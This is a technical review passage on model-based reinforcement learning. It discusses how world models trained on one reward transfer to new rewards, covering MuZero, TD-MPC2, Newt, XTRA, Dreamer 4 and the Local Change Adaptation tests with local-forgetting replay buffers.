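The pretrained MuZero and Q-learning agents both had lower regret on the new tasks than agents that learned them from scratch. MuZero also had lower regret than Q-learning, though only slightly on ML-45. Anand and colleagues call this weak positive transfer and suggest several reasons why it wasn't stronger.

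One possible reason is that the training data came from agents pursuing the training tasks, so the model may have been inaccurate in the situations that the new tasks required. They proposed adding an exploration phase to fix this. Walker and colleagues later added one to a MuZero variant, which still had only a small, temporary lead in Meta-World, so biased data is unlikely to be the whole problem.

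Another suggestion is that the rewards of the training tasks shaped the latent states too strongly. If the main problem was that details were missing, reconstructing images should have helped on the new tasks, and it hardly did. This counts somewhat against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a model that reconstructs images can still miss small details. (Anand and colleagues penalized the worst pixel as well as the average error to reduce this problem.)

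They also suggest that the difficulty lies in discovering the new reward, which the agent must do even with a perfect model of the environment. In Rajeswar and colleagues' experiments, discovering the reward was much of an obstacle only where rewards were sparse. Anand and colleagues used Meta-World's dense rewards, so discovery alone probably explains less of the difficulty here, although the agents still had to infer the goal from the rewards they received.

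The experiment can't separate these explanations because the data weren't held fixed. An extra loss changes the agent's behaviour during training, and therefore the experience it collects. Every version also trained on rewards, and on 10 or 45 tasks instead of one. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding observations to reward training, not how a MuZero model with a single reward would compare with a reward-free model trained on the same data.

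### Where the model's predictions go wrong

A new reward usually calls for a new policy, so the model needs to be accurate for actions that the old policy rarely took. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured this accuracy. They trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, training continued long after the agents became competent, which let the researchers study the model at many stages.

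For a given starting state and a sequence of h actions, they calculated

| Σₖ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ − Σₖ γᵏ r̂ₜ₊ₖ |, for k from 0 to h−1,

where r is the reward that the sequence really earns and r̂ is the reward the model predicts. For example, the pole-balancing task gives one point for each step before the pole falls. If a sequence of eight actions makes the pole fall after three points, but the model predicts that it stays up throughout, then without discounting the error is five. The measure uses only the encoder and the dynamics network, so good value estimates can't hide a bad model.

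He and colleagues first evaluated each model on its agent's own policy, which had collected the training data. The predictions were almost perfect over one or two steps, but the errors grew steadily with the horizon, even though the horizon never exceeded the number of steps used in training (ten in the control tasks and five in Breakout). The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for this policy.

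Next, they tried every possible sequence of four actions, or eight for the pole, and ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose each one. In all three environments, the error tended to be larger for less likely sequences. This pattern grew stronger with training, possibly because the agent's behaviour became less varied.

They also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the agent's policy from another. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training made large errors when evaluating the better policies the agent would learn later. This limits planning, since an agent can't find a good policy by searching in a model that predicts the policy will do badly. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for good and bad policies to earn different rewards.

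Search still helps MuZero, and He and colleagues attributed much of this to the policy prior. They replaced the value network with random continuations inside the model, so that the result would depend on the model itself, and ran the search with and without the prior. Without the prior, searching in the learned model worked to some extent in the pole-balancing task but failed completely in the other two environments, while the same search with a perfect simulator did much better. With the prior, searching in the learned model improved on the policy network in both control tasks, but not in Breakout.

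Their explanation is that the prior keeps the search close to familiar actions, for which the model is more accurate. To check this in the pole task, they measured the model's errors along the paths the search explored and found that the errors were smaller when the prior guided the search.

He and colleagues never changed the reward, but their result suggests a problem for an agent whose reward changes. The old prior guides the search towards actions that were good for the old task. Suppose the prior gives one move 99% and another 1%, and the first move earns nothing under the new reward. If both have an estimated return of zero, the search tries the first move about 99 times before it tries the second, so a search of 50 simulations would never try the second. During training, MuZero adds random noise to the prior, which makes this less extreme. With a uniform prior, the search would try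 the second move immediately, but it would also enter regions where the model is unreliable.

The agent can escape this by training a new policy, but that requires either practice in the real environment or an accurate model. Some of the inaccuracy probably comes from narrow data rather than the training target. Any model would be less accurate on actions that were rare in its training data, and He and colleagues did not train one with another loss for comparison. They expect that losses based on observations may generalize better when data are scarce, but leave this question to future work.

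Training without reward doesn't guarantee an accurate model either. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, compared DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three very simple control tasks. Only LeWorldModel trains without reward. For each model, they checked how well the latent states predicted over many steps matched those encoded from what really happened.

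DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could score highly even when their predictions went wrong within a few steps, and their policy and value networks may have made up for the poor model. LeWorldModel has no such networks and relies on planning in the model. Its predictions from camera images weren't good enough to solve the tasks. All three models had particular trouble with velocities, which a single image doesn't show. A reward-trained agent can therefore score well despite model errors that become apparent only when its task changes, though a reward-free model may also have errors. The study didn't include MuZero or change the tasks' rewards.

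### Tying the reward to named properties

The method of Tamassia and colleagues, described earlier, is one way to keep a model trained on one reward usable for others. It predicts the reward only from a few named properties of the state. They started from DreamerV3 instead of MuZero, so their model also reconstructs images.

In a grid with one goal square, for instance, the named properties are the agent's coordinates x and y. A network estimates a probability for each possible x and y from the latent state. The predicted chance of reward is then

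P(x = x_goal) · P(y = y_goal).

If the model gives the goal's column a probability of 0.9 and its row 0.8, the predicted reward is their product, 0.72. The user can set a new goal by changing only the two coordinates in the formula.

Tamassia and colleagues tested this in two grid worlds, two 3D environments seen from the agent's viewpoint, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. All five gave one point for success and nothing otherwise. In the first four, the agent trained to reach the middle of the top-right room and then had to reach the room in the opposite corner. In Sokoban, it had to push the boxes to new targets.

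They first gave the model a new goal and let it plan with tree search, without further training. Models that received coordinate labels throughout training succeeded in 75.6% of attempts on average. The same search with a perfect simulator succeeded in 79.3%, which suggests that the planner caused most of the failures. But in the bigger 3D environment, the model succeeded 89% of the time from the easiest starting position, 11% from the middle one and never from the hardest, with nine attempts from each.

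In another test, the agent trained a new policy in imagination for the new goal. With fully labelled coordinates, it adapted almost immediately in all five environments. DreamerV3, using Plan2Explore's method of adaptation, failed in all five. When its whole world model could also change, it succeeded only in the smaller grid.

The comparison is uneven, so this is weaker evidence against ordinary latent states than it looks. The other model received coordinate labels that specified exactly what to preserve, and DreamerV3 did not. DreamerV3 also failed to learn the original task reliably in Sokoban and the larger grid, so its failures there aren't only failures of transfer. Plan2Explore transferred well to many tasks with a similar procedure, so the sparse rewards or the narrower data may have caused much of the difference.

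A version without any labels is a fairer comparison. It still predicted rewards through a small set of properties, but training determined what those properties represented. Like DreamerV3, it fitted a new reward predictor to relabelled experience. It adapted in four of the five environments, so the structure seems to help by itself, though each result comes from three runs.

The user still needs the labels to change the goal directly. Without them, the model's "column 3" might represent something quite different from the actual column 3, in which case a new formula would reward the wrong states. Labelling only possible goal locations, such as the centres of the rooms, often worked almost as well, but the user can then rely on the formula only for goals in those places.

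Even in the grid worlds, the chosen properties rule out some simple tasks. The coordinates show whether the agent has reached its goal, but not which way it is facing. The latent state probably represents that direction, since the agent needs it to move, but a formula that uses only the coordinates can't reward the agent for facing north.

### The missing controlled comparison

To measure how much training for one reward hurts a model's performance on others, researchers could train several models of the same size on one fixed dataset, such as one that predicts rewards, values and policies, another that predicts observations, and a third that predicts both. They would then give each model the same labelled data for each new reward and the same planning method. Some of the new rewards should depend on details that did not matter for the original one, because theory predicts the largest difference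 between the models in those cases.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this experiment. In one of the closest studies, Hafner and colleagues compared training targets within Dreamer, but tested each agent on the reward it had trained with. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), another close study, trains models on several targets with equal budgets, then checks how well they predict video and the real-world success of given policies, but doesn't use them to pursue new rewards.

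*Task-Induced Representation Learning* (Yamada, Pertsch and colleagues, 2022) is the closest match. It trained encoders with different targets on the same recordings of several tasks. Some encoders learned to reconstruct images, predict future ones or match related frames. Others learned from the tasks, for example by predicting the values of the recorded behaviour or imitating its actions. Each encoder was then the starting point for learning a task that was not in the recordings.

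The encoders trained on task information did better, in some cases learning the new task with half as much experience, so reward training doesn't always make transfer worse. The environments were full of distractions, such as unrelated videos playing behind a robot, or trees and shadows along a road. An encoder that predicts images may waste capacity on these, as with the wallpaper in the earlier argument for training on rewards.

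The choice of tasks also favoured training on rewards. For a walking robot, the recordings covered standing and walking in both directions, and the new task was to run. In the robot-arm environment, every object in the new tasks had appeared in at least one of the old ones. Yamada and colleagues state that training on rewards can succeed only if whatever matters for the new task also mattered for at least one training task. This is more likely when there are several training tasks than when there is one.

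Their experiment also transferred only encoders, so it doesn't test whether a reward-trained dynamics model predicts the consequences of unfamiliar actions. Results from He and colleagues suggest that predicting these consequences may be the harder part for MuZero. Even if an encoder preserves the position of every object on a table, the agent will plan badly if its dynamics model has learned what happens to only one of them.

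## Multi-task agents: one model trained on many rewards

In the junction example, training on a second reward ruled out models that merged or swapped the two end states. A decision-focused model might therefore become reusable if it trains on enough different rewards.

This argument applies to rewards in the same environment. An agent that trains on 80 tasks with 16 different robots has only five rewards per robot, and it learns little about how a robot arm moves from making a simulated cheetah run.

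The argument also assumes that all the tasks share one model. Multi-task agents often receive a task code, a list of numbers that identifies the current task. If the encoder and the dynamics network also receive this code, the agent can in effect learn a different model for each task. At the junction, it could merge the two ends when given the code for reward A and keep them apart when given the code for reward B. Its value predictions would be correct for both, but its training would not determine what it predicts when given the code for a third reward. In practice, a network of limited size has to share much of what it learns between tasks, so only experiments can show how well the model works for new rewards.

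### TD-MPC2 and its learned task code

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, trained one decision-focused model on up to 80 tasks. Their agent, also called TD-MPC2, has five parts, and all of them receive the task code e:

- encoder: z = h(s, e)
- dynamics: z′ = d(z, a, e)
- reward: r̂ = R(z, a, e)
- value: q̂ = Q(z, a, e)
- policy: â = p(z, e)

Here s is the observation, a the action and z the latent state. The agent learns a code for each task along with the networks. It has no decoder. Apart from the policy, which learns to choose actions with high values, the networks train together to minimize

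Σₜ λᵗ [ ‖z′ₜ − h(s′ₜ, e)‖² + ℓ(r̂ₜ, rₜ) + ℓ(q̂ₜ, qₜ) ].

The first term compares the predicted next latent state with the one the encoder produces from the real next observation s′. The other two measure errors in the predicted rewards and values. The factor λ, which is at most 1, gives later steps less weight.

To act, TD-MPC2 searches for good action sequences in much the same way as Rajeswar and colleagues' planner. It scores each sequence by

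Σₕ γʰ R(zₕ, aₕ) + γᴴ Q(z_H, a_H), for h from 0 to H−1,

where H is the length of the plan. If the plan is short, most of this score comes from the value network. With a three-step plan, a discount of 0.99 and a constant reward, Q supplies 97% of the total. Even with a perfect dynamics model, then, the agent can't plan well for most new tasks until it has learned new values.

The 80 training tasks consist of 50 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and 30 tasks from the control suite, 11 of them new. The data came from 240 agents, each trained on a single task, and included behaviour from random to expert. On these training tasks, the average score out of 100 rose from 16.0 for a model with 1 million parameters to 70.6 for one with 317 million. This shows that larger models can learn more tasks, but not that they transfer better to new ones.

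To test transfer, Hansen and colleagues trained a 19-million-parameter agent on 70 tasks and fine-tuned it separately on each of ten others. After 20,000 steps (20 episodes in the control suite or 100 in Meta-World), it scored about twice as high as an agent trained from scratch.

Most of the new tasks closely resembled old ones. For example, the walker had already learned to walk and now had to run, and the robot arm had learned to open a door and now had to lock one. Hansen and colleagues started each new task with the code of a similar old task, which they chose by hand. They didn't try any other starting codes, so it's unclear how much of the gain depends on this choice.

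The test also does not show which networks produced the benefit, because the agent kept and continued training all of them, and a walker that can already walk has a useful policy as well as a useful model. The benefit varied between tasks, and Hansen and colleagues suspect that it depends on how similar the old task was and how well the agent had learned it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists multi-task transfer among the open problems for TD-MPC2.

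### Newt: 200 tasks described in words

Newt, the successor to TD-MPC2, replaces TD-MPC2's learned code with a written instruction, such as "Push the soccer ball to the goal location." A pre-trained language network turns the instruction into numbers, so the agent can take instructions for tasks it has never seen. Hansen, Su and Wang trained Newt on 200 tasks, including robot control, simple arcade games and Atari (*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, 2025).

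Each task came with 10 to 40 demonstrations by a TD-MPC2 agent trained only on that task. Newt first trains all its networks on the demonstrations, then interacts with the tasks for 100 million steps, an average of half a million per task. During this second stage, half of its training data still comes from the demonstrations, and its policy learns partly by imitating recorded actions. The demonstrations help most on tasks where an agent would rarely find the reward alone.

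Newt reached an average score of 0.438 on the training tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without instructions, its average fell to 0.371, and scores dropped most in environments where the observations don't reveal the task. Numbering the tasks worked about as well as describing them, so the instruction seems to serve mainly to identify the task when the model has already trained on it.

Hansen and colleagues also prepared 20 new tasks, some with new robots, and fine-tuned Newt on each separately, without demonstrations. Before fine-tuning, Newt scored 0.192, compared with 0.013 for an untrained agent. After 100,000 steps, it scored 0.868, compared with 0.480 for an agent trained from scratch.

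Newt's zero-shot score was therefore only 22% of its score after practice. The 0.868 doesn't show that Newt did better on new tasks than on its training tasks, because a single agent had to perform all 200 training tasks, while each new task had its own fine-tuned copy. The new tasks may also have been easier, since an agent trained from scratch quickly reached 0.480 on them.

Unfamiliar words explain some of the poor zero-shot performance. In six new pushing tasks, Newt succeeded 0.3% of the time when the instruction named the object correctly. When Hansen and colleagues replaced the object's name with "cube", a word from the training instructions, success rose to 21.0%. But in pick-and-place tasks, the same change reduced success from 10.5% to zero.

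The networks and the physics were the same with either wording, so a low zero-shot score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent hasn't learned what the task requires. But Newt's encoder and dynamics network also receive the instruction, so an unfamiliar word could distort the predicted movements as well as the predicted rewards. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

More direct evidence about the dynamics comes from eight tasks in which Newt planned up to 48 steps ahead and carried out the plan without feedback, although its training covers only three steps at a time. In most of them, it did almost as well as when it kept replanning. It had trouble with a walking robot, whose predicted movements drifted, and with random events in an Atari game. The dynamics network thus seems fairly accurate for the actions Newt usually chooses, but may be less accurate for those it rarely chooses,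 as MuZero's was.

When Newt began practice, planning in the model did worse than following the policy learned from demonstrations. Hansen and colleagues attribute this to the value network's inaccurate early estimates. They therefore kept the planner close to that policy and relaxed this constraint over the first 12% of training.

A multi-task agent can also learn a dynamics model without using it to plan. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MR.Q, which learns to predict future latent states and rewards but never uses these predictions to compare plans. If an agent like this transferred as well as Newt, the main benefit of learning dynamics would be better latent states rather than the ability to simulate the future. *PWM* describes a method that trains policies in simulations from a pre-trained multi-task model, instead of searching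 for a plan at every step.

### Transfer between Atari games

In *On the Feasibility of Cross-Task Transfer with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Hansen and colleagues (2022) tested more directly which networks transfer. Their method, XTRA, has no task code and uses EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that also learns to predict its next latent state. Each task is a different Atari game, so the environment changes along with the reward.

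Training one model on several games at once worked poorly. Xu and colleagues instead trained a separate teacher on recordings of each game, then trained a single student to reproduce the teachers' values and moves and to predict the recorded rewards. The student had 100,000 steps to learn a new game. To keep it from forgetting what it had learned, they continued to train it on the old games as well, with the combined loss

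L(new game) + Σᵢ ηᵢ L(old game i).

The old game's weight, ηᵢ, depends on how often the two games would change the network in similar ways. At each step in a test period, XTRA computes the cosine similarity between the gradients of the two games' losses. The weight is the fraction of steps in which this similarity exceeds 0.1, so 70% of steps gives a weight of 0.7.

XTRA scored on average 36% higher than EfficientZero on shooters and 11% higher on maze games when the old and new games were of the same type. It did worse than EfficientZero on two of the five maze games, Amidar and Wizard of Wor. In another experiment, the student first learned eight varied games, then beat EfficientZero on four of five new games but did worse on Seaquest.

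These three failures look different when the size of the network is taken into account. XTRA has a larger encoder than the standard EfficientZero, and Xu and colleagues also trained this larger network from scratch:

| New game | Games learned first | Standard network, from scratch | Larger network, from scratch | Larger network, with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | four maze games | 109.7 | 84.2 | 90.2 |
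| Wizard of Wor | four maze games | 1,033.1 | 928.8 | 985.0 |
| Seaquest | eight varied games | 1,100.2 | 770.8 | 749.5 |
| Krull | eight varied games | 5,663.3 | 5,590.6 | 7,735.8 |
| Hero | eight varied games | 9,315.9 | 6,815.1 | 10,631.8 |
| Phoenix | four shooters | 10,954.9 | 3,071.0 | 14,579.8 |

Transfer slightly improved the larger network in Amidar and Wizard of Wor and made little difference in Seaquest. The larger network was already worse at these games without transfer, and transfer didn't make up for it.

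Continued training on the old games may also have interfered with learning Amidar and Wizard of Wor. Without it, the pre-trained agent scored 121.8 and 1,246.1 respectively, better than the standard network. But across all ten shooter and maze games, the agent beat EfficientZero by only 4% when it dropped the old games, compared with 23% for the full method. Much of the usual benefit therefore depends on keeping the old data as well as the old weights.

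Agents that had first learned four maze games did about as well on shooters as agents trained from scratch, while agents that had first learned other shooters did clearly better.

In the experiment with varied games, learning more games first raised the average score from 123% of human performance with no earlier games to 165% with two, 174% with four and 187% with eight. This is consistent with the idea that more rewards make a model more reusable, but each game also added a new environment and about a million steps of data.

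To find out which networks mattered, Xu and colleagues copied only some of them from the pre-trained agent before training on five shooter games. Copying the encoder alone helped slightly, and copying the encoder and the dynamics network together gave most of the benefit. Adding the networks that predict values and moves did not significantly change how quickly the agent learned, although they mattered for zero-shot play.

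In these games, the shared dynamics contributed more to fine-tuning than the shared policy and values. But EfficientZero's dynamics network also predicts the reward, so part of its contribution could be knowledge of what usually earns reward in shooters, such as hitting an enemy. Freezing the encoder helped early in training but later limited the agent's performance.

Pre-training on the same games barely changed the performance of CURL, an agent without a world model. Its average score relative to EfficientZero was 0.74 from scratch and 0.72 with pre-training. This comparison favours XTRA somewhat, because CURL, unlike XTRA, did not continue training on the old games.

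### Dreamer 4: video first, rewards later

Dreamer 4 learns how its environment works before it receives any rewards. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play in Minecraft, a game in which players mine materials and craft tools. The agent never interacted with the game during training.

In the first stage, two networks learn without rewards. One learns to compress video frames, and the other learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.

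The second stage introduces 20 tasks. The dynamics network receives a task code and learns to predict the players' actions and the rewards for each task, while continuing to predict video. Hafner and colleagues designed the network so that the code can affect the predicted actions and rewards but not the predicted frames. Unlike TD-MPC2, Dreamer 4 therefore cannot switch to different dynamics when the task changes.

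In the third stage, the dynamics network stays fixed. The agent trains its policy and a new value network in imagination, as earlier Dreamers do, with a penalty for moving too far from the policy that imitates human players. The penalty probably helps keep the agent in situations where its model is accurate, but it could also make tasks that no player attempted harder to learn.

Dreamer 4 reuses the video model for all 20 tasks, but the second stage changes the model's weights while training it to predict rewards and actions. The model that the agent uses for imagination is therefore no longer strictly reward-free.

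Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 one-hour episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. It was the first agent to find diamonds after learning only from recordings.

The paper also compares the full agent with one that stopped after the second stage and only imitated human players. That agent already did better than one that learned to imitate from scratch and one that started from Gemma 3, a general vision-language model trained on much more data. The features learned from predicting video were therefore useful even without imagined practice. Imagined practice raised success further, especially for the most difficult items. The comparison separates the benefit of the model's features from the benefit of using it as a simulator, but it doesn't measure transfer to a new task, because the policy learned the same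 20 tasks.

Dreamer 4's results are best compared with Newt's score of 0.438 on its training tasks, not with Newt's scores on unseen tasks, because the recordings included labelled successes for all 20 tasks and Hafner and colleagues did not give the finished agent any other tasks. The data also came from people playing the game, which covers mining and crafting much better than random exploration would.

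The video model needs few recorded actions. Hafner and colleagues trained it on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the players' actions for only 100 hours. By one measure of image accuracy, this gave 85% of the improvement from supplying all the actions. When they supplied actions only for the game's ordinary world, the model still achieved 76% of the improvement in two other worlds that look very different. Video without recorded actions could therefore supply much of a reusable model, although this experiment measured prediction accuracy, not success on tasks.

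### A reward-free model of 200 tasks

Hansen and Wang (2026) combined the two approaches in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They trained a smaller model, based on Dreamer 4, on recordings of 200 tasks, initially without rewards, and kept ten other tasks for testing.

The model's predictions often looked convincing but were wrong. Given an unfamiliar maze, for example, it could put the agent and the goal in the right places but show the walls of a maze it had seen in training. An agent planning a route to a new goal would then follow corridors that don't exist. In other cases, changing the action barely changed the predicted future, which would make it hard to compare plans.

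These errors were most common where there was little training data. The 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the frames, while the 20 smallest supplied only 0.7%. Sampling every task equally reduced the errors without new data.

For the unseen tasks, Hansen and Wang used signs of likely prediction error as an exploration reward, much as Plan2Explore uses disagreement. One sign was how much the prediction varied when the model started from different random noise. Training on 200 tasks let the model adapt to an unseen environment with as few as 50 new trajectories, but the agent still had to explore that environment to collect them. The data it collected worked nearly as well as data collected by people.

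Hansen and Wang conclude that such errors are inherently a problem of data coverage. This goes further than their evidence, because a model can also fail to learn something that is in its data, like the hidden coefficient in Vakalis's experiments.

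## When only one part of the reward changes: the Local Change Adaptation tests

Even an agent that has explored its environment thoroughly can mishandle a new reward if it has to discover the change by itself. In most experiments so far, the researchers announced the new task or let the agent practise it throughout the environment. In everyday use, an agent may get only one small piece of evidence. If a delivery robot finds that its usual charging station has become very slow, it should head for a different one next time, wherever it is, without first repeating all its old routes.

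Neuroscientists use this ability to tell planning from habit in animals and people, because a habit changes only through repetition, while a planner can apply one new fact everywhere. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test of this kind for artificial agents, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA).

### How the test works

An episode can end at two places, T1 and T2, which are far apart. In task A, reaching T1 gives a reward of 4 and reaching T2 gives 2. In task B, the reward for T1 drops to 1 and the reward for T2 stays at 2. Nothing else is rewarded, and the transitions are the same in both tasks. T1 lies inside a zone with a one-way border, so an agent that enters the zone cannot leave before the episode ends.

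In phase 1, the agent learns task A from starting points all over the environment. The reward then switches to task B without any signal, and in phase 2 every training episode starts inside the zone. The agent can therefore learn that T1 now gives a reward of 1, but it observes nothing outside the zone. The researchers periodically pause learning and test the agent from starting points outside the zone.

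Consider a state that is 10 steps from T1 and 14 steps from T2, with a discount of 0.97, as in the original gridworld experiment:

| | Value of heading for T1 | Value of heading for T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | 4 × 0.97¹⁰ = 2.95 | 2 × 0.97¹⁴ = 1.31 |
| Task B | 1 × 0.97¹⁰ = 0.74 | 2 × 0.97¹⁴ = 1.31 |

The agent should switch from T1 to T2, even though T2 is farther away. At this discount, a reward twice as large is worth up to 22 extra steps. The gridworld is only 25 squares long, so the best policy heads for T1 from almost everywhere in task A and for T2 from almost everywhere outside the zone in task B. The agent learned T2's location and reward in phase 1, so it only has to combine this with the new reward at T1.

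Van Seijen and colleagues originally added a third phase, in which the agent could train on task B everywhere, and measured how long the agent took to adapt. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) objected that almost any agent, with or without a model, can learn from direct experience in that phase, so they judged the agent in phase 2 instead. They classified an agent as adaptive if it performed almost optimally in phases 1 and 2, and as non-adaptive if it did so only in phase 1. If the agent never learned task A, they gave no verdict.

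### Three agents that look alike until the reward changes

Wan and colleagues compared three simple agents in the gridworld, where a quarter of all moves went in a random direction. Each agent learned a table of transitions and rewards. After every real step, it also used this model to update the value of one state. With a one-step model, the update is

V(s) ← maxₐ [ r̂(s, a) + γ Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

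where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and r̂ and p̂ are the model's estimates of the reward and the transition probabilities. The agents differed only in how far ahead the model predicted and which state they updated.

| Model predicts | State updated | Learns task A | Adapts in phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one step ahead | chosen at random | yes | yes |
| one step ahead | the current state | yes | no |
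| two steps ahead | chosen at random | yes | no |

All three learned task A about equally fast, so an ordinary test of learning speed would not have distinguished them.

The agent that updates only its current state fails because it stays inside the zone throughout phase 2. Its values there fall, but everywhere else they still reflect the old reward of 4. Suppose the state just outside the zone has an old value of 3.5, its neighbour farther out has 3.4, and the state just inside has fallen to 0.9. From the state just outside, the agent moves to the neighbour. From the neighbour, the state it just left has the highest value, so the agent moves back. It can repeat this forever without earning any reward.

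Wan and colleagues observed this kind of wandering in both agents that failed. Sarsa(λ), a model-free method, did better than either in phase 2 simply because it kept going to T1 and collecting the reward of 1.

The agent with a two-step model fails for a different reason. Its model predicts where the agent will be two steps after taking an action, but the agent's policy chooses the second step. By the end of phase 1, that policy heads for T1. If the agent steps towards T2, its next step usually takes it back, so the model learns that a step towards T2 leads to where the agent started. This prediction was correct under the old policy, but now that the agent needs to reach T2, it wrongly implies that stepping towards T2 makes no progress. Updating more states doesn't help, because every update uses the same misleading prediction.

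Van Seijen and colleagues found that this problem gets worse when the model predicts further ahead. They measured regret, which is roughly the number of training steps lost in phase 3 before the agent reliably reaches T2:

Σᵢ (1 − fᵢ) · Δ,

where fᵢ is the share of successful episodes in test i and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. After phases 1 and 2, the regret was 1,680 steps for a one-step model, 24,870 for a two-step model and 34,770 for a five-step model. When the agents learned task B from scratch, the order was reversed, and the five-step model did best with 34,510. Everything it had learned in the first two phases therefore saved it no time at all.

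The one-step agent in this comparison, which Wan and colleagues' test would classify as non-adaptive, updated only the value of its current state. Its regret was low because in phase 3 it could visit the states whose values were out of date. An agent that recalculated all its values at every step had zero regret, even when it learned its model ten times more slowly. The test thus distinguishes an agent that learns slowly from one that fails to use what it has learned.

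### MuZero

Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. T1 was at the top of the hill, and the car reached T2 by coming almost to rest in the valley.

MuZero's lowest regret was 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). With the same settings, MuZero had a regret of 15,210 steps when it learned task B from scratch, so the earlier phases cut its regret by 85%. They cut Sarsa(λ)'s by 42%. MuZero therefore reused a good deal of what it had learned, but an agent that planned perfectly with an accurate model would have had no regret. Doubling the number of simulations per move to 100 made little difference.

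Missing information is an unlikely explanation. T2 already gave a reward in task A, so MuZero's training created an incentive to represent it, which is not the case for details that never affected the old reward.

Wan and colleagues suggest that MuZero has a similar problem to the agent that updates only its current state. When MuZero visits a state, it stores the value its search calculates there as a training target. In phase 2 it visits only the zone, so the targets elsewhere still reflect T1's old reward. The search looks only a few steps ahead and relies on the value network for the rest. If this explanation is right, recalculating the stored targets with the current model should help. Wan and colleagues did not test that change, and they offer the explanation as only a partial one.

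### PlaNet and DreamerV2

PlaNet, a predecessor of Dreamer, searches for a good sequence of actions in its world model every time it acts, and has no value network. It could not solve van Seijen and colleagues' Mountain Car task, which takes 80 to 120 steps, so they could not assess its adaptation to local changes.

Wan and colleagues instead tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a two-joint robot arm, seen through a camera. The arm had to move its tip to one of two targets in opposite corners and stay there, earning that target's reward at every step. Both agents learned task A, but neither adapted in phase 2.

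Wan and colleagues then examined the rewards that DreamerV2's model predicted for different arm positions. The model overestimated the reward at T1 because the replay buffer, which stores past experience for training, still contained many visits to T1 with the old reward of 4. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues later found in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) that DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1.

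That number is what one would expect if half the stored visits were out of date. A network trained to minimize squared error predicts the average of conflicting labels. If a share p of the labels at T1 is still 4 and the rest are 1, the prediction is

4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p.

When p is one half, this gives 2.5. T1 looks better than T2 until p falls below one third, so the agent can collect a lot of correct evidence and still prefer the wrong target.

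Wan and colleagues also tried emptying the buffer at the start of each phase and refilling it with 50 episodes of random actions. This gives the agent an advantage, because someone has to tell it when the reward has changed. The prediction for T1 became correct, but those everywhere else became completely wrong. During phase 2, the network trained only on experience from inside the zone, which overwrote what it had learned about T2. This is catastrophic forgetting, a general problem with neural networks that train on one kind of data for a long time.

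DreamerV2 learned task B with the emptied buffer once it could train everywhere again, so the task was not too hard. With the full buffer, it still preferred the wrong target after much longer training in phase 3. Old data may not be the only problem there, since an agent that rarely explores will also be slow to find out that T2 is better.

Wan and colleagues identify four ways a method can fail these tests. Two are limited value updates and predictions that depend on the policy. The other two occur in neural networks, where old data interferes with learning if the buffer is large and the network forgets what it learned if the buffer is small.

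To check this diagnosis, they built an agent that avoids all four problems. It uses a linear model in which each state activates only a few of many features, so learning about T1 barely changes the predictions for distant states. It also practises planning from a large store of previously visited states. In Mountain Car, this agent performed nearly optimally in phase 2, even when half of its actions had random effects. A similar agent with neural networks did not adapt with any of the buffer sizes and sampling methods they tried.

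### Forgetting only what is nearby

An ordinary buffer discards its oldest experience when it is full. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed this rule in LoFo (short for local forgetting), which discards the oldest experience in the neighbourhood of the new experience. New visits to T1 therefore replace old visits to T1, while experience around T2 stays in the buffer.

The agent has to know which states are close together. Before the main training, it acts at random and trains a network f that turns each state into a list of numbers. For a state s, the next state s′ and a set of other states s̄, training minimizes

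‖f(s) − f(s′)‖² + (β − Σ ‖f(s) − f(s̄)‖²)².

The first term pulls successive states together, and the second pushes other states apart by a distance that β controls. The network then stays fixed. Whenever a new experience arrives, the buffer finds all stored experiences within a set distance of it. If their number has reached a limit, the buffer removes the oldest of those.

In an 8-by-8 grid seen as an image, for example, there were 256 combinations of position and direction, and the buffer kept at most 100 experiences of each. It therefore held about 25,600 experiences, compared with 1.8 million in the largest ordinary buffer. After 100 new visits to a state in the zone, none of the old experiences of that state remained. In Mountain Car, LoFo stored about 30,000 experiences, compared with 4.5 million.

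With LoFo, the neural-network agent that had failed in Wan and colleagues' experiments adapted in both Mountain Car and the grid. In the grid, two agents with large ordinary buffers did almost as well for a short time in phase 2, while their buffers held enough new data about T1 and still some old data about T2, but they got worse as the T2 data disappeared. Reservoir sampling, which keeps a random sample of everything the agent has seen, also failed in Mountain Car because it retains old rewards at T1 and experience from the zone gradually crowds out the rest.

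PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences of images, so deleting single steps would leave gaps. For these agents, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues deleted only the outdated reward labels and kept the images and actions. The model could then keep learning the dynamics from old sequences without relearning the old reward. Both agents came close to the best possible return in phase 2. DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 at T1 and retained its reward prediction for T2. It also adapted when the target positions changed from episode to episode.

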